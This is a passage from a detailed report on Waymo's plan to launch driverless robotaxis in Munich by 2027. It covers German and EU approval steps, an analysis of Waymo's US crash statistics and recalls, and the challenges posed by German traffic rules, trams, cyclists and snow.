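The keeper draws up the area and submits a digital map of the roads, together with a description of the service and proof that the supervisor can always reach the cars. Several cars of the same design can share one approval. The authority then checks four things:

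- the car can handle these roads by itself, judging by its operating permit;
- the roads meet the car's technical needs;
- the service won't impair the safety and flow of traffic, or put people in significantly more danger than the usual local traffic does;
- no other public interest, such as protection from noise and pollution, stands in the way.

The authority must consult the City of Munich unless the city is itself the responsible authority. Under this requirement, called *Benehmen*, the authority has to take the city's view into account but can decide against it. If the city feared that robotaxis would clog its streets, it could argue that they impair the flow of traffic or harm another public interest. It is unclear how much weight such an argument would carry.

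Where the federal government runs a motorway, the state authority and the federal motorway company both decide whether a service can use it. A service that used the motorway to reach Munich's airport would therefore involve the federal company, as well as the municipalities outside the city.

The authority can attach conditions to its approval, including an initial ban on carrying passengers or goods. This gives Waymo a legal way to drive empty cars around Munich before it opens the service. This stage would come late in the process, however, and the ban could delay Waymo's usual employee rides.

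Industry complains more about this step than about any other. According to Bitkom, authorities interpret the rules differently from place to place, which causes long waits and uncertainty. They can also order new tests of abilities the KBA has already checked. It is unclear whether adding a few neighbouring streets requires a full new assessment. Bitkom wants the state authorities to assess only the roads, and eventually wants the KBA to take over the whole task. This would probably save time, but a state authority may know more than the KBA about a difficult junction in its own area.

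The federal transport ministry published a guide in 2024 to help the states reach similar decisions, but its criteria are only recommendations. Leicht told TÜV NORD that approving an operating area is completely new for the state authorities and that lawmakers haven't specified in detail which tests the approval requires. She and her team are helping to draft rules for these tests.

In spring 2026, testing organisations were still planning a practice run of the approval procedure. *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026) outlines a project to find out whether the rules work in a real case, with the Technical University of Munich defining the conditions in which the car will drive. An earlier simulation, with the KBA and the state of Baden-Württemberg, had to skip the real drive because the organisers had no vehicle. Experience with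 the procedure was still limited, and the new project could help Waymo by giving people in Munich some.

### Registration and daily checks

Registration is the simplest step. The keeper presents the operating permit, the approval of the operating area and proof of liability insurance, and the registration office issues the papers and number plates. The papers must record the approval of the operating area, so changing the area can require new papers for every car in the fleet. Bitkom wants to keep the approval separate from the registration papers because it expects operating areas to change often.

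Once the cars are running, the keeper has to check each one every day before it starts work, starting with a test drive and then the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. Each car also needs a full check every 90 days and an official inspection every six months. Bitkom considers the fixed 90-day interval and the test drive unnecessary because modern systems monitor themselves. These duties add costs, but they shouldn't delay the launch if Waymo sets up its depot and hires qualified staff in time.

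### The European route

Waymo could also seek an EU type approval, which covers all vehicles of the same design and is valid throughout the EU. The KBA can grant this approval too. Regulation 2022/1426 contains the technical requirements for automated driving systems. Among other uses, it covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers within a defined area, which fits a robotaxi service.

So far this route is only open to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year in the EU. The European Commission explained in 2022 that companies had tested only a few prototypes and that it wanted to gain experience first. It planned to develop rules for larger series by July 2024, but the limit still applied in May 2026, when the Wissenschaftliche Dienste completed their paper. The limit would hardly affect a small first fleet in Munich, but it would be a major obstacle if Waymo wanted to expand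 quickly across Europe.

Even with the European approval, Waymo would also need approval for its operating area. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to prove that the car is safe within its area, but German law also requires a separate approval for the area itself. Waymo's third option is to get a national approval in another EU country and ask the KBA to recognise it as equivalent, but the KBA would then have to compare that country's requirements with the German ones.

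Other changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026 help Waymo only a little. In early 2026, the German government introduced a bill to bring the terms in the StVG closer to international usage, mainly for Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. In February 2026, Bitkom called on Germany to adapt its safety standard to a future UN regulation on automated driving systems. Common international rules would make it easier to approve the same car in several countries, but Bavarian officials would still have to judge whether particular junctions are suitable.

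### How far other companies have got

On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4, although the AFGBV had been in force for almost four years. About ten roughly Level 4 systems had test permits in June 2024, and none of them had received an operating permit about 22 months later.

This record is less discouraging than it looks, because many of the projects were small trials with buses and shuttles, often run by local transport companies together with universities, and some were never meant to become regular services. In 2017, the first driverless bus in Bad Birnbach, a spa town in Lower Bavaria, ran along a short fixed route at 15 kilometres per hour, and its safety driver had to steer around any vehicle that stopped in front of it. A company with a working robotaxi business is in a very different position. Still,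 large companies have also been testing in Germany, and they hadn't obtained the permit either.

Volkswagen and Moia offer the closest comparison. Their electric vans have been driving themselves in two Hamburg districts since 2025, with safety drivers on board. Selected residents have been able to book rides since July 2026, according to Holzer, but this is still a pilot project. Volkswagen expects the KBA to approve driverless operation in Hamburg by 2027, up to about two years after these tests began. TÜV NORD also says the German trials are supposed to run without a safety driver after about two years.

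Other competitors are at an earlier stage. Holon, which builds a small driverless bus, has had a test permit for all of Germany since the end of 2025. Momenta, a Chinese company that works with Uber, announced in early August 2026 that it had received one too, and planned to start testing in Munich before the end of the year. Neither permit allows the company to carry passengers without staff on board. Transport companies in Berlin, Hamburg and Munich hope to put their first fully approved shuttles and buses into regular service in 2028 at the earliest.

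In the spring of 2026, no vehicle could legally carry the public in Germany without a responsible person on site. Moia's pilot rides and Momenta's test permit did not change that.

### Whether the end of 2027 is realistic

Waymo has several advantages over the companies that sought approval before it. It already runs a driverless service in American cities, so it doesn't have to develop the technology while it seeks approval. Its years of driving data could help it build a safety case much faster than a start-up with a few test vans. It also has the support of the federal and Bavarian governments. If Volkswagen gets its approval first, the KBA will already have been through the process once. Waymo can also start with a small fleet in a small area, which should make approval simpler for the state authority.

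The timetable is nevertheless tight. Waymo has about fifteen months for work that will have taken up to two years in Hamburg even if everything goes well. Once it has mapped the city, it needs the operating permit, the operating area and the registrations in that order, and none of the authorities has a deadline for deciding. Waymo usually tests without anyone at the wheel before it opens to the public, which is difficult under the German test permit. Leicht thought no one could reliably predict whether regular operation would begin within two years, as manufacturers and transport companies were hoping in March 2026.

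The decisive date for a December 2027 opening is around June, when Waymo would need to have the KBA's operating permit. That allows three months for approval of the operating area and another three for driving without passengers and then with employees. Both periods are only guesses, and the first is optimistic for an authority that may never have handled such an application.

A driverless service by the end of 2027 is therefore possible, but 2028 seems more likely. If the KBA hasn't issued the operating permit by the summer of 2027, the original date will be very hard to keep.

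Waymo could still offer some rides in 2027 with safety drivers on board, as Moia does in Hamburg, if it has the necessary passenger licence. This would not be the "fully autonomous service" that Waymo says it is working to bring to Germany that year.

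## What Waymo's crash record in the United States shows

On city streets in the United States, Waymo's driverless cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The evidence is strong, and some of it comes from outside the company. Evidence on deaths and on freeways, the American counterpart of the Autobahn, is limited. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a collision. In November 2026, a series of such mistakes led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

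### The figures in the announcement

The multiples that Waymo quoted for Munich are easier to compare with other figures as percentages. Six times fewer crashes with cyclists means that Waymo's crash rate per mile is one-sixth of the human rate, or about 83% lower. By the same calculation, 14 times fewer crashes with pedestrians is a reduction of about 93%, and 16 times fewer serious-injury crashes is a reduction of about 94%.

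Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes over the roughly 170 million miles its cars had driven by the end of 2025, and 95% fewer in the data to June 2026. It also describes the 95% reduction as "20x fewer". The earlier 92% reduction is equivalent to 12.5 times fewer. When the reduction is already this large, a small change in the percentage changes the multiple a lot, so the percentage is the more stable measure.

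The Munich figures, which cover over 350 million kilometres, match the data to March 2026 that Waymo published in June (Waymo, 2026). Those data cover more than 220 million miles (about 354 million kilometres) and show a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles, or 5.6 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the "16 times" Waymo announced because it covers every crash with a reported injury, however slight, while "16 times" covers only crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The March data contain both results, 94% for serious injuries and 82% for injuries of any kind. Waymo announced the more impressive result and labelled it correctly.

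### What counts as a crash

Waymo explains its method on its Safety Impact hub web page. The method starts with the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Operators must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Many of these crashes are very minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

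Human drivers rarely call the police about a scratch, so a comparison of all crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo therefore concentrates on more serious outcomes:

- **Any reported injury:** someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car.
- **Airbag deployment:** an airbag went off in any of the vehicles. Waymo also counts separately the crashes in which its own car's airbags deployed.
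- **Serious injury or worse:** according to the police report, someone suffered an incapacitating injury or died.

The classes overlap, so a fatal crash also counts as an injury crash. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, but only those with no human driver in the Waymo car. If it can't get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury class, so the number of serious-injury crashes could rise later.

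Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hit one of its properly parked cars. It also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nobody, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. Police statistics treat human drivers in much the same way, so the comparison is consistent. Neither set of figures would include a crash in which a car forced a cyclist to swerve and fall but didn't touch them.

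Waymo also has to count vehicles consistently. Its own figures count only its cars and their mileage, so they measure crashed vehicles per mile. For human drivers, Waymo therefore divides the number of crashed vehicles, not the number of crashes, by the miles driven. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Across the United States, human drivers have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure as the human benchmark would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

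### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense city centres. This method matches areas, not individual routes, although Quartz (2026) wrote that the human drivers were travelling identical routes.

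For the broadest injury category, Waymo also corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the recorded human rate by about 1.47 (1/0.68). This national estimate may not fit every city, but without the correction Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%.

Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If police records miss some of these crashes too, the true human crash rate is higher than the benchmark, and Waymo's advantage is larger than it claims.

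Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals with its results to show how much could be due to chance. Their width depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's own cars have had, because human drivers cover billions of miles and their crash rate has comparatively little statistical uncertainty. The intervals don't account for errors from a badly chosen benchmark or a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

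### The results up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences on the hub.

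| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 19 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 5.5 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 5.6 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 13 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 7 |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 5 |

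The most striking result, the 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes, rests on about three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, as did the Munich announcement. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers in the March data. Together with the 94%, that implies about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones, a ratio of 16 to one.

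Chance can strongly affect a count of only three crashes. A fleet with a long-run average anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8 crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. Compared with the 48 expected crashes, the true multiple could therefore be as low as 5 or as high as nearly 80. "16 times" is a reasonable central estimate, but the data are too limited to make it precise. Even a multiple of 5 would be a large improvement on human driving.

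The size of the reduction also varies from city to city, mostly because human drivers' crash rates do:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

San Francisco strongly influences the overall figure. Waymo drove 30% of its miles there, but the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%. The reduction depends on how dangerous the local human drivers are, so no single American figure applies to other cities.

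Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, against an expected 72. The advantage was smaller in front-to-rear collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. A careful driver can't always avoid being hit from behind, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can make such crashes more likely. The hub doesn't separate the two cases or list who was at fault.

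### Can outsiders check the company's figures?

Waymo collects the data, its researchers developed much of the method, and it has an interest in the result. Its published studies have gone through peer review, but while reviewers can expose a weak method, they usually don't check every crash.

Waymo has made its crash record easier to check independently than most companies do. The injury counts are based on reports that federal law requires, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects that some are missing. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage, the crash identification numbers and the data behind the benchmark. Outsiders can redo the calculation, but they have to trust Waymo for the number of miles.

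The best outside evidence is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. The study counted crashes serious enough for a police report, a wider class than the injury crashes in Waymo's figures, so one would expect a smaller reduction. In a Waymo study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, the reduction was 55% for police-reported crashes and 80% for injury crashes.

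Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin in the IIHS study. The Austin result probably rests on few miles, because Waymo only opened to the public there in 2025, after the study period. Waymo's own data to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles.

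Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was unconvinced, pointing out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort than data for human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but errors in matching the data would have to be very large to erase a threefold difference.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require Waymo's mileage. If a system is especially good at junctions, junction crashes should make up a smaller share of its total than of human drivers'. The paper's results agree with Waymo's on junctions and single-vehicle crashes. They support only part of Waymo's case, because the method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall and the data cover every company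 that files reports with NHTSA, not only Waymo.

Insurance claims offer another check, because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the larger study, which covers 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These studies aren't fully independent either, because Waymo took part in them, but the insurance figures would be hard to explain if Waymo's crash rate were low only because of how it counts crashes.

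### Which human drivers should Waymo be compared with?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, tired, distracted or driving old cars. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace average driving. It doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

The larger Swiss Re study deals with part of this objection. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking and similar features, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains very little of the difference. Waymo has also compared its system in simulations with a hypothetical driver who is sober and always watching the danger. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many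 miles they drive.

Taxi drivers would be an especially useful comparison for Munich, but Waymo says there are no public data of sufficient quality. An early, small study from San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers over about one million driverless miles. Its competitor Cruise crashed considerably more often than the human drivers. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that robotaxis in general are safe. It also does not support Roeder's comparison with taxi drivers.

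The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving at night, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should. The comparison doesn't cover snow, because the five cities get very little of it.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty to a passenger or a charging station, so they have fewer people on board to injure. Waymo replies that its injury figures include everyone outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats are unlikely to explain much of the result.

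Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may not describe the current system. His concern is fair, since an update can introduce a fault that years of good data would hide. So far, the overall figures show no sign of a decline in safety. More than a third of the miles in the June 2026 data were not in the data through December 2025, yet the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%.

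All these rates are per mile, so they don't account for how a robotaxi service may change the amount people travel by car. A Waymo that replaces a human driver could drive up to 5.6 miles for each mile replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo says on its hub that total driving would have to grow by more than 80%, but that limit doesn't follow from its figures. A ride taken instead of the underground replaces no driving, so it adds to the expected number of injury crashes.

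### Too few miles to measure deaths

In the United States, a little more than one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would lead to only three or four deaths, so one more or one fewer would change the result substantially. The rate on city streets may also differ from the national one. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for them. The "serious injury or worse" class includes deaths, but a reduction in that class doesn't prove an equal reduction in deaths.

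There are reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's cars have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, and Waymo designed them to keep to the speed limit. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran this test itself, and a simulation of past crashes can't include new kinds of mistakes that only a computer would make.

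Reimer thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Before each software release, Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests, to decide what is safe enough. It doesn't claim that its crash statistics determine this.

### Freeways and the faults that crash rates miss

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. Its safety comparison covers only ordinary streets because Waymo doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical one. The most serious official action against its service in 2026 concerned freeways.

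The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove past closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and issued a recall in June that covered 3,871 of its driving systems, according to NHTSA. A recall for a software fault usually means that the company reports the defect to the regulator and installs an update, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

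In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo changed the system and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

The changes didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November alone, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder.

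On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo continues to run tests with specialists at the wheel and to operate its service on ordinary streets.

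Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One covers the closed freeway lanes and has no final fix yet, so Waymo has stopped the cars from using freeways. The other covers cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected that fault with a software update. Both faults concern abilities that the AFGBV requires of a driverless car.

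Waymo says that none of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in its injury statistics even if those included freeways. A few incidents among hundreds of thousands of weekly rides don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. But road workers have little protection from a car that enters a closed work zone at speed, and the absence of injuries so far may be partly luck.

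The incidents also show that several Waymo cars can make the same mistake in the same place on the same day, because they share software. When one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next will usually get it right. Sharing software does let Waymo correct the whole fleet at once, provided the correction works.

There are similar doubts about a repair to how Waymo's cars respond to school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign from its side, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo passed a stopped bus, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could start moving again before the bus had finished letting children on or off.

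More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, opened its own investigation. On 9 November NHTSA began examining 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, counts 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no fines over school buses since March, which may mean that a later update helped.

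Flooded roads led to another recall in May 2026. On faster roads, a Waymo could slow down but fail to stop after detecting water that might be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

In January 2026, NHTSA also opened an investigation after a Waymo hit and injured a child near a primary school. Unlike the school bus violations, this crash appears in Waymo's injury statistics, as one of about 183 injury crashes. That total doesn't show whether a careful human driver would have slowed down earlier outside a school. NHTSA can investigate this by examining how the car behaved before the impact.

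## Whether the American record carries over to Munich

Much of Waymo's driving skill can carry over to Munich. A system that notices pedestrians in San Francisco should notice them in Munich too. But the 82% reduction in injury crashes can't be applied to Munich, because it compares Waymo with American drivers on American streets. Munich has different traffic rules and colder winters, and Waymo may use a newer vehicle there than the one behind most of its record. Local tests can show how well the cars deal with trams or snow, but they will be far too short to show how often the cars seriously injure someone.

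### How Waymo prepares for a new city

Denver is a useful example because it has snow and Waymo recently completed the whole process there, from testing to public rides. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) describes the stages before the public launch. Waymo began testing and collecting three-dimensional data on the streets in September 2025. Some cars had a paid specialist in the driver's seat who was not driving. By August 2026, Waymo's employees had been riding in the cars for more than a month, and many cars were driving around empty. That September, Waymo began gradually admitting members of the public from a sign-up list, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

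Waymo first has to build a high-definition map of Munich. The map starts to go out of date as soon as a road crew moves a sign or a kerb. Where the map differs from what the sensors detect, for example at new roadworks, the car has to follow what is really there.

Supervised driving then exposes mistakes that engineers didn't foresee. If a safety driver has to take over because the car misjudged a junction, the engineers can recreate the scene in a simulation. They can make the cyclist faster or hide the pedestrian behind a van to see how the software responds. On its Munich page, Waymo claims billions of miles of simulated driving. Simulation makes it easy to repeat a rare event thousands of times, but it's only as good as its model of how people behave. If simulated Munich cyclists rode like cyclists in Phoenix, the software would learn to expect the wrong behavior.

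The engineers then change the software and test it again. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes one system that works in all the company's cities, rather than a separate driver for each. This shared system is the best argument that American experience will help in Munich, but it also means that Waymo has to check whether a change made for Munich causes trouble in Phoenix.

Waymo decides when to remove the safety driver using the same safety case it relies on for software releases. Its announcements for Denver and Munich give no minimum test distance or maximum error rate, so outsiders can't tell how close Waymo is to that decision in either city. In Germany, the authorities must also agree.

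Waymo took about a year in Denver and has about fifteen months in Munich. The technical preparation could fit into that time, even with unfamiliar rules. The German approvals, which have no equivalent in Denver's timetable, are the bigger threat to the launch date.

### What each sensor contributes

Waymo's cars combine several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Waymo (2026) described the newest set in February, when it began driverless operation with its sixth-generation system.

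| Sensor | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colours, signs, traffic lights and fine detail | Dirt, ice and poor visibility |
| Lidar | Exact distances and shapes, by day or night | Falling snow and heavy rain |
| Radar | Distance and speed in almost any weather | Less fine detail than a camera |
| Microphone | Sirens and railway crossings, sometimes before they are in view | Wind noise |

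Suppose a cyclist without lights rides along a wet street at night. The camera may show only a dark shape. Lidar measures the shape's distance and outline, and radar measures its speed. The software combines the data from all three sensors and predicts where the cyclist will be in a few seconds.

These abilities should carry over well, because a bicycle in Munich looks much like one in Los Angeles. Some details will need new training, such as the two-tone siren of German emergency vehicles. But a car can detect something correctly and still respond wrongly. The American cars that set off too early from a stopped school bus had evidently detected it, so the fault was in how the system applied the traffic rule. Traffic rules are also the biggest difference between driving in the United States and in Germany.

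### Signs and priority

German signs rely mostly on shapes and symbols, while American signs use more words. A few signs are misleading for anyone trained in the other country. In the United States, a yellow diamond warns of a hazard ahead. In Germany, a yellow diamond with a white border marks a priority road, where traffic from the side streets has to wait.

At a German junction without signs or lights, drivers give way to traffic from the right. This is usual in residential areas with a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour. American cities often put stop signs on every approach instead, and whoever arrives first goes first. If a tree hides a German priority sign, or the map leaves it out, the car could apply the wrong rule and pull out in front of someone.

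The rules for turning right at a red light also differ. Most American drivers may turn right on red after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. German drivers may do so only where a sign with a green arrow allows it.

These rules are not hard to program, but predicting how people apply them is harder. At a narrow junction, a German driver with priority may wave someone else through, and two drivers who arrive together may use eye contact to decide who goes first. Waymo needs to drive locally to learn these habits.

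### Trams, bicycles and tight streets

Waymo already drives among trams in San Francisco, which can't swerve and need a long distance to brake. At some German stops, passengers step from the tram straight onto the road. Drivers may then pass on the right only at walking pace and with enough space to rule out any danger, and they must wait if necessary. German law has a similar rule for buses that stop with their hazard lights flashing.

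These rules resemble the American school bus rule that Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken, but they require more judgement. At a Munich tram stop, the car has to decide whether passing slowly is safe or whether someone is about to run for the tram. A good test would include crowded rush-hour stops as well as quiet ones.

In Munich's traffic, a driving mistake is most likely to hurt someone when it involves a cyclist. A driver turning right must yield to cyclists going straight, who may be on a path behind parked cars where the sensors can't detect them until late. Cyclists may also ride against the traffic on many one-way streets. Drivers overtaking a cyclist in a German city must leave at least 1.5 metres.

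Waymo's cars have a good American record with cyclists, but they may meet many more cyclists per kilometre in Munich. If they meet three times as many and handle each one as well as they do in America, they will have three times as many crashes with cyclists per kilometre. The same is true of human drivers, so the fair comparison is with human drivers on the same Munich streets, not with Waymo's own rate in Phoenix.

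Waymo also has to prevent its passengers from opening a door into a cyclist's path. Its Munich page mentions a "Safe Exit" feature that alerts them to approaching cyclists. The sliding doors of the newer Ojai vehicle would reduce the danger further, because they don't swing outwards.

Waymo's cars have already encountered Munich's tunnels, as the first photograph Herger published shows. Satellite navigation doesn't work there, so the car has to find its position from the map, its sensors and the movement of its wheels. Long, uniform walls offer few landmarks. A tunnel is also a bad place to stop if something goes wrong, and the radio link to the control centre may depend on equipment inside the tunnel. Several of Munich's tunnels are part of the Mittlerer Ring, a busy ring road with long stretches that have no traffic lights. It is legally a city road, but parts of it look more like the American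 freeways where Waymo has had its most serious trouble with lane closures.

On narrow streets where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, two drivers who meet have to work out who backs into a gap. A very cautious robotaxi could wait a long time and block the street. Such delays would not appear in crash statistics, but they could quickly annoy residents.

### What London and Tokyo have shown

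Waymo has already had to learn foreign rules in London and Tokyo, where it is also running tests. Traffic in both cities keeps to the left, which changes almost every turn, so the move from the United States to Munich is easier in that respect. British signs also resemble German signs more than American signs do, so London should be useful practice.

The reports on these tests describe where the cars go and who sits in them, but not how often a safety driver had to take over or which rules caused trouble. Preparation has taken longer in Tokyo than in Denver. Waymo still had drivers on board in Tokyo seventeen months after the trials began, while Denver had a public driverless service after twelve. Traffic rules may explain part of the difference, but so may the approvals or the partners' caution.

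The foreign tests show that Waymo is willing to work on unfamiliar rules for a long time. They are weak evidence that it has mastered those rules, because it had not yet opened a driverless service in either city when the reports appeared.

### Does Waymo drive in snow?

Waymo says on its Munich page that Munich won't be its first winter city, because it already operates in several American cities where it snows every year. But Kirstaedter wrote in August that the company still keeps safety drivers on board in American cities with harsh winters.

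Kirstaedter's statement was already too broad, because Waymo no longer keeps a safety driver in every car in its snowy cities. A few days before the Munich announcement, Chuang rode in a Waymo in Denver and described others driving there with nobody inside. Denver gets about 56 inches (142 centimetres) of snow in an average year, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. In early October, Waymo also began tests without safety drivers in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

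Waymo's answer is correct, but it omits how little snow some cities with yearly snowfall get and, more importantly, whether the cars drive in it. Before Denver, the coldest city with a Waymo service was Nashville, which gets less than five inches (13 centimetres) of snow a year. A company can also operate in a snowy city and take its cars off the road whenever it snows. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesperson, told Smart Cities Dive that "in the immediate future" the company would pause in snowfall, as a cautious driver would. When Denver opened to the public, TNW noted that Waymo had not said whether the cars would drive in snow.

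As of December 2026, Waymo runs a driverless public service in a city with heavy snowfall, but it has not yet carried paying passengers there through a full winter. In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described the Detroit area's winter as a test still to come.

Metzger reported in the local paper Westword that Denver had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century while Waymo was testing there, so the new vehicles got little practice in snow. Waymo replied in Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that data from snowier places would prepare the whole fleet. It has tested in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada, and by October 2025 it had collected tens of thousands of miles in snow. That was equal to less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million miles it had driven without a driver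 by then.

### Why snow is difficult

Snow covers lane markings and hides kerbs, and ploughs leave piles that make the street narrower than it is on the map. In MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025), an expert named Rajamani explained that lidar and the map can still locate a car when snow hides the lanes. Lidar works less well while snow is falling, and Rajamani expected Waymo to stop service beyond a certain threshold.

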